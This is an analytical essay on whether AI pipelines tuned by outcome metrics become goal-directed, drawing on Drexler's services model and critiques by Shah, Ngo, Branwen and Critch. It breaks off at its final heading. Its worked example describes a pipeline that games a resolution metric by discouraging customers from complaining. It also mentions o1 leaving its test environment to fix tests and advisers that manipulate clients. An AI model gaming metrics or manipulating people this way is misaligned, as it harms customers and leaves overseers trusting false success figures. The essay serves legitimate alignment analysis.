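# Tuning composed AI services by outcome metrics, and whether the whole becomes an optimizer

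## What it means to tune a composed AI system by its outcomes

Many AI products consist of several models and programs that work one after another. A customer-service assistant may have one component that searches the company's help pages, another that ranks the search results, and another that writes the reply. Engineers can improve each component separately. They can also make changes anywhere in the product, measure a final result, such as the share of customers who do not write in again, and keep the changes that improve it. Companies increasingly use a program to make and measure these changes. Does a product tuned this way come to pursue the measured result, even though each component still does only a narrow job?

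### Services and composites

The term "service" is used here as in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler defines services as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has returned the translated text. High-level services work by employing and coordinating lower-level ones.

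A composite, which engineers usually call a "compound AI system", is several services together with the code that connects them. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tuning methods, describes one as a directed graph. Each node carries out an operation, such as a call to a language model, a document search, or a call to an outside tool, and has its own input, output and parameters. Each edge has a yes-or-no condition that determines whether one node's output passes to the next, so a finished composite can still take different paths for different queries. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) uses a looser formula, f(L, C, D), where L is the language models, C is the other components, and D is the design that connects them. Both definitions include the connections in the system, so two products that use the same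 models but connect them differently are different composites.

Fin, the support agent made by the customer-service software company Intercom, is a working example of a composed AI system. Intercom describes a pipeline that fetches 40 possibly relevant documents, reorders them with a more thorough model, and passes roughly the top five to ten to a language model, which writes the answer. A diagram of Fin on OpenAI's website also includes stages that refine the query and validate the result.

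Whatever does the tuning is the tuner: a search program, a training algorithm, or a team that runs experiments. Lee and colleagues write its task as

$$\max_{\Phi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu(\Phi(q_i), m_i)$$

Here Φ is the composite, the q's are N example queries, each m is the information needed to grade an answer, such as a correct label, and μ is the outcome metric, the number the tuner tries to raise. A rollout is one complete run of the composite on one task, from input to score. Because rollouts cost money, *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026), which compares methods for tuning prompts, adds a limit on how many the tuner may run.

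The formula has no term for how well any component does its own task, so a component's behaviour counts only through its effect on the final answer. Changing or selecting a composite system on that basis is called outer optimization. Optimization pressure is how far this process moves the system from what engineers would have built without the metric.

### Four things a tuner can change

Prompts are the easiest part to change. They are the plain-language instructions that a language model receives with each task, and a tuner can rewrite them without changing the model. *Simplicity Goes Far* lets the wording of every module's prompt vary but keeps the model weights and the flow of control fixed, so the tuner can call the models but not alter them.

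A tuner can also change the system's structure and code, including which components exist, what order they run in and when a loop stops. For a language model, this includes the harness, which is the code around the model that controls what it sees, which tools it may call and what happens to its output. Of the 26 tuning methods in the survey by Lee and colleagues, half let the tuner change the structure. Several of these represent the composed system as Python code, so the tuner can add conditions and loops.

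Ten of the 26 methods require fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model. Fine-tuning adjusts a component's weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, so it changes the component itself and not just its instructions or its connections to other components.

Finally, the tuner can choose which version to deploy. A team builds two versions, sends live customers to each, and keeps the one that scores better on the outcome metric. Neither version changes during the comparison. Yarullin, a machine-learning scientist at Intercom, reports that the company replaced the component that reorders documents with one of its own, and that the swap had a statistically significant effect on the share of conversations Fin resolved. He withholds the size of the effect for competitive reasons. The component's task is to order documents, but the company judged it partly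 by whether conversations were resolved.

### Tuning the parts and tuning the whole

Engineers have reason to tune a composed system as a whole, because improving one part can make the whole worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement. A team replaces one model with another that scores higher on its own test, and a model further down the line gets worse, even after the team retrains that later model on its new inputs. One cause is a mismatch between the two models' tests. For example, an image model that learns to tell cats from dogs may improve by representing all dogs almost identically, which leaves a later model that uses those representations with little information for telling breeds apart. Sometimes the later model is too simple to exploit the better input, or has too few training examples to learn how. The effect also appeared in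 the paper's experiments on a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images.

Composites of language models have the same problem. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimas* that a component early in the chain may have no information about which inputs work well for later components. They therefore learn a separate "local reward" for each component. They sample two candidate outputs from a component, run the rest of the composite from each, and label the output that led to the higher final score as better. They then train a model on many such pairs to score the component's outputs without a full run each time. They report an average improvement of 11.92% over strong baselines across five systems.

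Each component is tuned to increase its own reward. But the paper proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the settings that maximize a component's local reward are the same ones that maximize the final score with the other components held fixed. The local reward is the outcome metric, translated into terms that apply to one component. So having its own reward doesn't show that a component's job is still narrow, and to judge that, one has to know where the reward came from.

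### A support pipeline and two variants

In an invented example, a company answers support tickets with four services. A classifier sorts each ticket by topic, a retriever finds relevant help articles, a drafter writes a reply, and a checker compares the reply with the articles and blocks false statements. The tuner scores the pipeline by the share of tickets that customers do not reopen within seven days.

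Before tuning, 700 of 1,000 tickets stay closed. Suppose, for simplicity, that those 700 customers had their problems solved and the other 300 all came back. The tuner tries two changes. Variant A finds better articles and solves 50 more problems. Variant B solves no more problems than before, but its replies end by asking customers to fill in a form with the ticket number and a new description of the fault if the problem persists, instead of inviting them to write back. Of the 300 customers with unsolved problems, 80 give up.

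| Version | Solved | Unsolved, customer gives up | Reopened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 0 | 300 | 70% |
| Variant A | 750 | 0 | 250 | 75% |
| Variant B | 700 | 80 | 220 | 78% |

The tuner has access only to the last column, so it keeps B. This is metric gaming, because the number went up without the pipeline doing any more of what the number was meant to measure.

Testing the components individually would not have caught this. Under B, the classifier sorts as accurately as before and the retriever finds the same articles. The drafter's replies contain nothing false, so the checker correctly passes them. No component has the aim of suppressing complaints, no prompt mentions complaints, and the manager who chose the metric may only have wanted problems solved. B is in production because it scored 780 on that metric, compared with 750 for the alternative.

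Real metrics resemble this one. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* gives resolution rate as the main measure of Fin's performance and a price of $0.99 per resolution, and it separates "assumed" resolutions from the rest. Zendesk, a competitor, counts a conversation with its bot as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if, among other conditions, an AI evaluation has confirmed that the bot's response was relevant. That check would catch some bad replies but might not catch B's, which are relevant but tiresome to follow up. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports that under Zendesk's new pricing, customers pay only for the interactions that its AI successfully resolves.

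### A goal, or only a choice between versions

Has the pipeline acquired a goal of keeping tickets closed, or has a process outside it merely picked a version?

Here, a system counts as goal-directed if the outcome it brings about is the best predictor of its behaviour, and if it finds new routes to that outcome when the old ones are blocked. As long as nothing changes, variant B gives the same replies whether the pipeline is goal-directed or the tuner merely picked B. But suppose the company blocks the current route by adding a one-click "reopen" button to every message. If the tuner merely picked B, the score drops back to about 70% and stays there until somebody runs the tuner again. If the pipeline is goal-directed, its replies shift towards some other way of keeping customers quiet, with no further tuning.

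For B as described, the score drops, because B differs from the original only by a paragraph about a form, and that paragraph provides no way to search for another route. This case is easy to judge because no component receives the score, the drafter carries nothing over from one ticket to the next, and the tuner has changed only text. If the tuner had instead trained the drafter's weights on the score over many thousands of varied tickets, the drafter might have learned something more general than one paragraph, and nobody could tell by reading the prompt.

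Whether the system finds new routes also depends on whether the tuner counts as part of it. The pipeline alone may not find them, but a tuner that runs every night would respond to the new button by trying more variants and keeping whichever one brought the score back up.

### Where the question comes from

Drexler proposed that AI could become very capable as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, with no central agent that has its own goals. He was arguing against the view of advanced AI as a single agent of that kind. He worried little about strong optimization in this setting because he expected that optimizing a system for a bounded task would keep it to that task.

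Drexler conceded that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviours "must be a real concern", and he did not claim that composites are safe by construction. He saw no bright line between agents and non-agents. He called for more study of the conditions under which coupled services might start to behave like an agent, and his list of research topics includes end-to-end learning in structured systems. The support pipeline is one of the cases he left open. It is a set of bounded services, as he recommended, and a tuner has optimized the set for an outcome in the world a week later.

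In 2019 this was mostly a question about the future. Drexler's examples of automated search were programs that looked for better neural-network designs and training settings, and he noted that people still had to define what such programs searched over. People mostly still do, but developers now also use automated search to tune products in daily use. With DSPy, an open-source framework for building and tuning language-model programs, the user supplies examples and a metric. DSPy generates variations of the instructions, tests them on the examples and keeps the highest scorers. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a guide to one of its search algorithms, states that the optimizer "selects for what the metric rewards".

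DSPy's own list of production users includes Shopify, Databricks, JetBlue, Moody's and AWS. Most entries are only a line or two long and give little information about results, but some clearly describe composed systems. According to DSPy, the software company RadiantLogic uses it for a data assistant with four modules, which route the query, extract context, turn text into database queries and summarize tables. Developers also tune components that check output. Decagon's *Optimizing GEPA for production* describes tuning the prompt of a supervisor model that judges conversations.

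*How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) gives a fuller account, from the file-storage company Dropbox. Engineers there used to improve the company's chat agent by reading its failures, editing the prompt and trying again. Now a program proposes new prompts, replays them on past internal chats and scores the results with language models that act as judges. The team had first tuned these judges to agree with human graders. The program produced six candidate prompts in its first two weeks, compared with five manual changes in the previous month. After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and total token use, a measure of how much text the models process, fell by 5.4%. Jumani and Meyerzon do not report a separate human count of those gains, so part of the 26% may reflect answers that score better with the judges without being more complete.

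As guardrails, the Dropbox team limited most edits to small, targeted updates and added automatic checks on a prompt's structure, completeness and size. Variant B would probably pass these checks, since it is also a small, well-formed edit. Dropbox's choice of metric protects it better, because the judges read the answer and the steps that led to it, and don't treat a user's silence as proof that the answer was good.

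## The view that outcome tuning makes the composite an optimizer

The most direct statement of this view comes from a 2019 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, about Drexler's report. A commenter, jvmancuso, asked why the services Drexler described could not learn from one another's errors. The example was a language-modelling service whose output feeds several others, such as text classifiers, keyboard auto-correction and machine translation. Each of these could send information about its errors back to the language model, which would then adjust its internal representation of text to suit those services.

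The commenter then conjectured that a set of services is equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent if it can be written as a "stochastic computation graph" and trained end to end, meaning that training adjusts all the services together to improve the final result. Such an agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

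### The graph behind the conjecture

The graph comes from *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015). Its nodes are joined by arrows that never form a loop. Input nodes hold values set from outside, including the parameters being trained. Deterministic nodes compute a fixed function of the nodes that feed them. Stochastic nodes draw a random value, with probabilities that depend on the nodes that feed them, much as a language model draws its next word. Some deterministic nodes are costs. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the expected sum of these costs.

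The support pipeline from the previous section fits this description. The classifier's topic, the retriever's articles, the drafter's reply and the customer's reaction are stochastic nodes. The only cost is 1 if the customer reopens the ticket and 0 otherwise. For a parameter θ that affects the cost only through one component's random output w, the main theorem of Schulman and colleagues reduces to

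$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\log p(w \mid \text{inputs})\; Q_w\right]$$

Here p is the probability that the component produces w, and Q is the sum of the costs downstream of w. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) gives the intuition that training makes an output more probable when samples of it led to lower total cost.

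Suppose the drafter ends one reply in ten with variant B's form and the rest with an invitation to write back, and that a single parameter θ sets the log-odds of the form. Of 1,000 tickets, 100 get the form and 22 of those are reopened, as are 270 of the other 900. The formula gives each reopened ticket a weight of 0.9 if its reply had the form and −0.1 if it did not, so the total is 22 × 0.9 − 270 × 0.1 = −7.2. The total is negative, so raising θ lowers the expected number of reopened tickets, and training makes the form more common regardless of why tickets stayed closed.

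The reopened ticket also depends on the classifier and the retriever, so the same loss trains them. This training doesn't require a model of the customer. Schulman and colleagues point out that when a random output stands between a parameter and a later node, the later node's probabilities need not be known.

The theorem therefore supports part of the conjecture, because a single expected cost can be used to adjust every trainable component. But it gives only the direction of a small improvement. It doesn't guarantee that training reaches the lowest possible cost, or predict how the trained system will handle tickets unlike those it trained on. The commenter added the equivalence with an agent without proving it. The commenter also thought that many networks of services might not fit the graph usefully, particularly if some services create and attach new ones.

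Even so, the commenter saw a spectrum, from training every service separately, to training some groups jointly, to training all of them together. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose summary of Drexler's report had started the discussion, broadly agreed. His main worry about the language-model example was that people would find the shared representation harder to read as it adapted to the services that used it.

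### Shah's two questions

After an email exchange with Drexler, Shah separated two questions that people had been arguing about as one: whether advanced AI systems will be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and, if they are integrated, whether they will have long-term goals.

Shah predicted that for any given task, modular systems will come first and integrated ones will gradually replace them once developers have enough computing power, data and model capacity. His main evidence was that performance had jumped in computer vision, language processing and robotics when engineers replaced modular designs with end-to-end training. He also noted that people still understand one another far better by intuition than through the explicit theories of psychology. He limited the claim to performance on the task and accepted that structured systems cope better with unfamiliar conditions.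 Drexler disagreed because he expected broad capabilities to divide naturally into separate competencies.

Products such as Fin only partly support the prediction. A large model trained end to end writes the answer, but the pipeline around it is still modular.

Shah was much less sure about long-term goals. He thought it reasonable to expect integrated systems to stay specialized for bounded tasks, without searching broadly for long-term plans. His prediction about structure therefore does not by itself imply that composites become goal-directed. He still worried about inner optimizers, search processes that arise inside a trained model and may have their own aims.

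### An overseer that combines the services

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, described how bounded services could lead to a system with goals. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), named after Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", he grants that developers might build many bounded, effective modules. Combining them to do well on new tasks is itself a difficult task, and seems to require a broad understanding of the world. A service trained to do this, which Ngo calls an overseer, would allocate work to the others. It would probably need very long training episodes, because it would have to carry out and monitor complex plans. If the overseer is goal-oriented, it can use the modules to reach its goals. The modules' narrowness offers little protection, since the overseer is only useful if some combination of them can perform most complex tasks.

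The support pipeline has no overseer, because its four services always run in the same order. But the company could add a planner that decides which services to call for each ticket, whether to offer a refund and when to send a follow-up, and train it on whether customers stay quiet for a month. If somebody then added a "reopen" button, the planner would have other actions available, and training might have taught it when to use them.

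Ngo expected Drexler to reply that an overseer could itself consist of bounded services. The disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete with one that learned its own structure. Ngo doubts it could, because he thinks people aren't smart enough to know how the best cognitive structures work. He argues that if developers let training decide what each module does, "service" loses its meaning, since one could equally call each lobe of the human brain a service. Shah agreed in the comments that the answer depends on how well tasks decompose.

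Ngo also expects companies to take people out of the process for efficiency. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep one, and may give the consolidated system an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. Shah countered that a human check need not slow a company much if AI advisers do most of the thinking. Ngo replied that this human would be there only to press a stop button.

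### Why developers would keep tuning

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that both markets and machine learning favour agents over tools. He defines a tool as a system that only supplies information, such as driving directions, and an agent as one that acts on its own.

The economic half of Branwen's argument applies directly to outcome metrics. He points out that people want to find a particular photo, not to get a low error rate on an image-classification test. A component's own score is a stand-in for what the customer wants, so developers have a reason to replace it with something closer to the result. People also slow the process down: if a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the rest can't make it more than twice as fast. He cites YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video to training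 with REINFORCE, another name for the method in the formula above.

He also argues that the ability to act improves learning. A system that can choose which data to request, how long to compute and which design to try next will learn more than one that cannot. He describes a possible service in which a customer uploads data and a loss function measured in money, and a top-level network searches for the best design. Such a service would tune directly on a business outcome. He adds that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

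Much of Branwen's evidence involves choices far smaller than the word "agent" suggests. One example is attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Attention improves performance, but it doesn't make a network look for another route to an outcome when somebody blocks the first. Branwen gives good evidence that developers gain by letting systems make more choices, but weaker evidence that those choices add up to a goal. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 is a single general model, and the question here is about composites of narrow ones.

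In March 2021, AI researcher Andrew Critch extended the argument beyond individual products. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he describes processes that tend to finish regardless of which agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people can lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explains in a comment as tkgilbert that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, account for such outcomes better than the particular agents do.

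Critch's main example is a fictional economy called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, those that automate less fall behind, and control gradually passes from people to machines. In another version, engineering jobs are automated first and the result is the same. He treats competitive pressure as a control loop that favours faster production and eliminates slower production. By the end, each company's objective could loosely be called maximizing production, but it is really a large, opaque set of parameters that training shaped to yield productive business practices.

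Something similar could happen to the support pipeline. Suppose one vendor's engineers notice what variant B does and withdraw it, while a rival keeps it and advertises the higher resolution rate. If buyers compare only the rates, the rival wins their business and variant B spreads, even if nobody at either company wants to discourage customers.

One commenter objected that a fully automated company that served its shareholders well could compete just as efficiently, and asked at what point it would act against their interests. The answer depends on whether tuning gives companies the objectives their owners intended. Critch's stories assume it does not, but they only illustrate a mechanism and are not evidence that it operates. Critch prefers not to call these processes agents because he thinks the term would confuse more than it would help.

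### The shared argument

No one of these writers asserts every step below, but together their arguments run roughly as follows.

1. When a tuner trains or selects a composite by an outcome metric, it shapes every part it can change according to that part's effect on the metric, whatever the part's official task.
2. With enough computing power and data, composites tuned as wholes outperform those whose parts and connections people specify.
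3. Competition therefore pushes developers to tune more of the product together, on metrics closer to the results they are paid for, with fewer people in between.
4. On long and varied tasks, the composites that score best are those that can find new routes to the outcome when old ones fail.
5. So enough tuning produces composites that are goal-directed towards the metric, even if no component was built to pursue it.

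The claim that the metric shapes every part is the best supported, since it follows from the definition of outer optimization, and the theorem shows how it can work for trained components. The claims about performance and competition rest on past cases and economic reasoning, and both could hold for some tasks and fail for others. The claim about new routes has the least support. Ngo's overseer makes it plausible for systems that plan, but Shah thought even an integrated system might stay within a bounded task. In Critch's account, the persistence is a property of the market and not necessarily of any one product.

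### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The LessWrong conjecture's conclusion is also too easy to satisfy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, because a function can assign that history a higher value than all others.

To construct one, let π be the rule that determines what a composite does in each situation, and let h be a complete history of events. Then define

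$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A composite that follows π always scores 1, so it maximizes U. The support pipeline did this before any tuning, and so would a pipeline that gave every ticket the same irrelevant answer. The conjecture is only that the composite is equivalent to *some* utility-maximizing agent, so it is true of these systems too, and end-to-end training isn't needed to make it true.

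The argument that a system can maximize some function without being goal-directed is an old one. Branwen quotes Holden Karnofsky, who proposed "tool" AI in 2011, conceding that one could fit a utility function to the actions of Google Maps, as to any set of actions. Karnofsky still denied that Google Maps seeks to maximize anything. Shah later used the same argument against "coherence arguments", which hold that an agent whose choices nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximizing expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his case to two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed.

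The objection also weakens a claim on the other side. In Ngo's summary, Drexler argues that rational agents are provably equivalent to utility maximizers, but that systems made of such agents need not be, since their members may compete or criticize one another. But U can be written for a group of competing agents as easily as for a single agent. Both sides need to specify which utility function they mean for their claims to be substantial.

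### A claim that could turn out false

For a composite, the obvious candidate is the outcome metric, named before anyone looks at the behaviour. The conjecture is then that, after enough tuning on a metric, a composite will act to raise that metric in situations its tuning did not cover, and will find new ways to raise it when somebody blocks the old ones. This is no longer true of every system. It is false of the recipe pipeline, because "it keeps tickets closed" predicts that pipeline's behaviour poorly. The metric also takes only one line to state, whereas U has to contain all of π and so predicts nothing beyond what π does.

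The claim can be given a rough number. Take the gain from tuning, block the route that produced it, and measure how much of the gain returns without further tuning:

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{blocked}} - s_{\text{untuned}}}{s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{untuned}}}$$

Variant B raised the score from 70% to 78%, and adding the "reopen" button brought it back to about 70%, so r is about zero. If the pipeline had found another way to keep customers quiet and got back to 76%, r would be 0.75. r is informative only if the change blocks the old route. Variant A would keep its gain after the button was added, because that gain came from solving more problems rather than from making it harder to complain.

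The failure of the original wording does not refute this stronger claim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments do imply a pressure on advanced AI to consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Tuning on outcomes is one possible source of this pressure. Consider a system that pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. Some utility function over histories rates this loop highest, but a tuner that scores what the system has at the end will discard it, because the loop leaves the system with the same apple and three cents less. Shah later said that deep reinforcement learning seemed a more plausible path to powerful AI than when he made his objection, and that this had made him more inclined to expect such systems to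 be goal-directed.

But discarding wasteful behaviour does not determine what a trained component has learned. A drafter might learn only to add the form, or it might learn to do whatever keeps customers quiet. As long as the form works on every ticket used in tuning, the tuning process does not favour either result.

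## The view that strong optimization for bounded tasks keeps systems bounded

Drexler's report suggests that computing power is one reason why tuning might favour the drafter that learns only to add the form. The more general drafter needs extra computing power to model why people give up and to choose between tactics. If the tuner penalizes the use of computing power, and the form works on every ticket, tuning will favour the simpler drafter.

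Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI in general. He thinks that strongly optimizing a system for a bounded task usually makes it less able to do anything else, and that this tends to make it safer.

### The race car and the bus

Drexler compares AI systems to vehicles, noting that a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. He likewise expects that an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a car, because route planning takes capacity that translation doesn't need. He writes that optimized components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". He thinks better performance on a bounded task means tighter constraints on behaviour, and that people have misjudged optimization by assuming the opposite.

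Drexler is answering the worry that a powerful system with a badly defined goal will find a harmful plan that nobody foresaw. Finding such a plan takes information, modelling and search that the task doesn't require. Developers can penalize the system for using these during optimization, and set the penalty well above the actual cost of computing if they want a narrower system. Drexler thinks this could remove even risks that nobody has considered, since the system would lack the means to form a harmful plan.

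In the LessWrong discussion of Drexler's report, the commenter ESRogs gave an example that supports Drexler's view. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, could probably train for much longer and become far stronger without ever trying to acquire more computers in the physical world. But Go is an unusually closed task, because a program can raise its score only through its moves on the board. ESRogs asked how much less bounded a task could become before training stopped producing systems that focus only on the task.

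Narrow systems don't always need less computing power either. Suppose the form works on some tickets, an apology on others and a small refund on the rest. One general skill at calming people down might then need less than a long list of separate tricks.

### Drexler's conditions

Drexler does not claim that all optimization makes systems safer. He expects it to do so when the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and when it assigns costs both to the use of resources and to off-task effects, by which he means unintended effects that matter to people. In symbols, a tuner would choose the system x that maximizes

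$$J(x) = V(x) - \lambda R(x) - \kappa E(x)$$

where V is the value of the result within the bounds, R is the resources used, E is the off-task effects, and λ and κ are positive weights.

With bounds alone, remote and long-term effects don't change V, so tuning neither favors nor discourages them. Stronger optimization reduces unwanted effects only if the objective also penalizes them. Drexler calls these conditions natural for AI services, which is a prediction about the objectives developers will choose.

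### The support pipeline's metric

The share of tickets not reopened within seven days meets the time condition because nothing after the seventh day counts. Tuning therefore does not push the pipeline towards plans whose benefits come next year. The company also can't tell from this metric when customers come back on the eighth day or quietly cancel.

The metric is only loosely bounded in space. Each ticket's score depends on only one customer, but it is decided outside the software, by whether that customer writes back, so anything that makes the customer less willing to complain can raise it. A translation service, by contrast, is finished once it returns the text.

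The condition on scope fails because the company wants the pipeline to solve customers' problems, but any customer who goes quiet counts as a success under the metric, no matter how the pipeline got that result.

The metric also does not penalize resource use. The company could easily add a penalty, since it pays for computing anyway, but this would not help against variant B, whose extra paragraph costs almost nothing. Variant A's better search might cost more, in which case the penalty would widen B's lead.

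Off-task effects are the worst failure. The 80 customers who give up under variant B are the kind of unintended effect that Drexler wants the objective to penalize, but the metric counts each of them as a success. Suppose the company phoned its customers to find out who had given up, and subtracted κ closed tickets for each one. Out of 1,000 tickets, B would score 780 − 80κ and A would still score 750, so the tuner would select A once κ exceeded 0.375. However, the company would have to suspect that customers were giving up before it could add this penalty.

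Drexler suggests using models that predict human approval, trained on large collections of opinions. Such a model might predict disapproval of B's form even if nobody at the company had thought about forms. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said he expected these models to exist in any case, if only because people want to sell products and influence politics. The same model could therefore help a tuner find replies that wear customers down.

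### Bounded work can have unbounded effects

Drexler also argues that optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. A tuner receives a task, a fixed amount of computing power and a short deadline, and returns a design. This doesn't require open-ended action in the world, and neither does optimizing the tuner.

Dropbox's prompt search fits this description well because it replays past internal chats. A live experiment fits it less well, because the company has to send variant B to customers to find out how they respond. Some of those customers give up, so the optimization affects people before anyone has chosen a winner.

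Limiting a service's work also doesn't limit the effects of using its output. Wei Dai, who had read Drexler's report in draft, asked why bounded time and resources would stop a planning service from responding to a request for a plan to cure cancer with one that causes human extinction. Dai imagined a developer who had removed human review and sent the plans straight to machines. Shah replied that the dangerous steps would at least be in the plan, where people could look for them, and not in the service. He thought this made the problem easier but admitted he couldn't really say why.

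Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, suspected that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software, and would want people to divide it into narrower tasks first. This fits the conditions above. Dai's planner counts as a service because it delivers a plan and stops, but its objective has no bounds in space, time or scope. So calling a system a service is not enough to show that optimizing it is safe.

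### Limits at the boundaries between components

Some of the limits Drexler describes don't depend on the objective. A component can't use or pass on information that is absent from both its training and its inputs, even if nobody can decode the messages components exchange. If the drafter never receives a customer's purchase history, tuning can't make it treat big and small spenders differently, unless the wording of their tickets reveals how much they spend. Drexler accepts that inference can blur these limits, but only to a limited extent.

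Drexler adds that digital systems can keep memory separate from task performance, so a component handles each task without learning from it. In his summary of Drexler's report, Shah objected that a trained system with access to an external memory might do its own planning, separately from the procedure that trained it.

Outer optimization also brings in information through the score. None of the four support services observes whether a customer comes back, but the tuner receives that fact and changes the drafter accordingly. Variant B works because many people won't fill in a form, which no component learned from its inputs. Drexler's principle still holds because he counts what enters during training, but an engineer who checked only the live data connections would miss the information from the score.

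### End-to-end training and the reply to Shah

Drexler considers his model compatible with end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains a whole system by trial and reward instead of training each service separately. He grants that this method tends to produce black boxes. He doubts only that developers would use it to build very broad systems, because a system that held witty conversations, drove cars and did AI research would have no obvious single objective to train on.

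He also expects components with wider experience to do better. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but rarely on roads, so a self-driving car needs a model of human behaviour trained on more than driving.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the support pipeline, which has one task and one objective. On Drexler's account, training its four services together would be an ordinary use of the method. Only the objective and limits on the system's information and resources could keep the result bounded.

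By email, Drexler rejected the intuition behind Shah's prediction that integrated systems will replace modular ones. He wrote that integrated agents seem more flexible and efficient only because of an illusion of simplicity created by "hiding mechanism in a conceptually opaque box". A single network that answered support tickets would still have to work out the topic, find the facts, write the reply and check it. Merging the services would only remove the points where engineers can watch these steps.

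This is a good answer to the claim that integration makes the work simpler, but a weaker one to Shah's evidence that end-to-end training had performed better in several fields. Parts that adapt to one another can score higher without making the whole simpler. Tuning only for closed tickets also does nothing to keep the system readable.

In the same exchange, Drexler wrote that flexible computation is simply useful for a bounded task, no matter how much foresight or knowledge the task requires. He would therefore allow long-range planning and broad knowledge inside a service, so keeping the system bounded depends even more on the bounds of the task.

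### Services that do their task well and cause harm

Drexler gives examples in which those bounds don't protect people. In one, developers trained the chatbot XiaoIce to form supportive emotional relationships with its users and to make conversations last as long as possible, which he says it does very well. Its objective violates his condition on time, since continuing a conversation always scores higher than ending it.

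He also mentions AI that makes games more addictive, builds comfortable filter bubbles, or tunes messages for appeal without regard to truth. He sees enormous scope for future systems to "please the people they harm", and thinks limiting the damage may raise intractable questions. Optimization sharpens these systems' focus, as he predicts, but the focus is on holding attention. Penalizing them for disapproval might not help much, because users welcome the service.

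Drexler also warns in the report that optimizing an AI adviser for results favours manipulating the client's decisions. He proposes optimizing instead for the results that would follow if the client took a given action. The support company could similarly score whether a reply's instructions fix the fault when a customer follows them. Variant B would score no higher than the original on that measure, since both solve the same 700 problems. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

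He recommends research on how to design stable, transparent systems, and on what characterizes systems in which coupled services could start to behave like an agent. He expects this risk to be more tractable than controlling a single self-modifying agent, partly because the components are stable. A tuner that retrains the components every night removes some of that advantage. He thinks people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, pose a particularly difficult problem.

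### What depends on choosing the metric well

Several of these protections would work even with a bad metric. A component still lacks the information developers keep from it and still has to finish within its time and computing budget. A seven-day window still excludes later effects from the score.

Whether stronger optimization reduces unintended harm depends on the metric. Tuning narrows a system towards whatever raises the score. If the score doesn't always match the intended task, a more thorough search is more likely to find the cases where it doesn't. Drexler allows that an optimized component might perform tasks nobody knows about, but argues that these won't both use substantial resources and be irrelevant to external objectives. This argument doesn't rule out Variant B's form, which uses few resources and raises the score.

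### What language models changed

Whether optimization removes unneeded abilities depends less on the metric than on the resources those abilities require, and language models have changed those requirements. Revisiting his report in 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, a single general model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that integrated systems must be more complex, though he did not consider the objection decisive.

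He still thought that services could stay focused. Developers adapt general models to particular roles with prompts and further training, and he judged the resulting focus flawed but still bounded. He was less comfortable about agents, because a language model can imitate many kinds of character and so could readily act out the worst kind of agent, whether or not that would be rational.

For the support pipeline, this undermines the argument based on computing resources. If the drafter is a general language model, someone else has already trained its off-task abilities, and a tuner that can only rewrite the prompt cannot remove them. The tuner could also use them with very little extra computing power, through an instruction such as "discourage the customer from writing back, using whatever approach suits the ticket". That instruction is shorter than variant B's paragraph about the form,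 and a capable model following it might respond to a new "reopen" button by changing its approach. Penalizing the use of computing power would no longer clearly favour the single trick.

Drexler also noted in 2023 that pressure for speed and economy still pushes developers towards smaller models. But greater capability increases demand, which increases total resource use and the number of unintended effects. He compared the selection of models to Darwinian evolution, which can produce agent-like tendencies over many generations, and warned that AI can evolve quickly.

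## The view that the optimizer is the tuning process, not the tuned system

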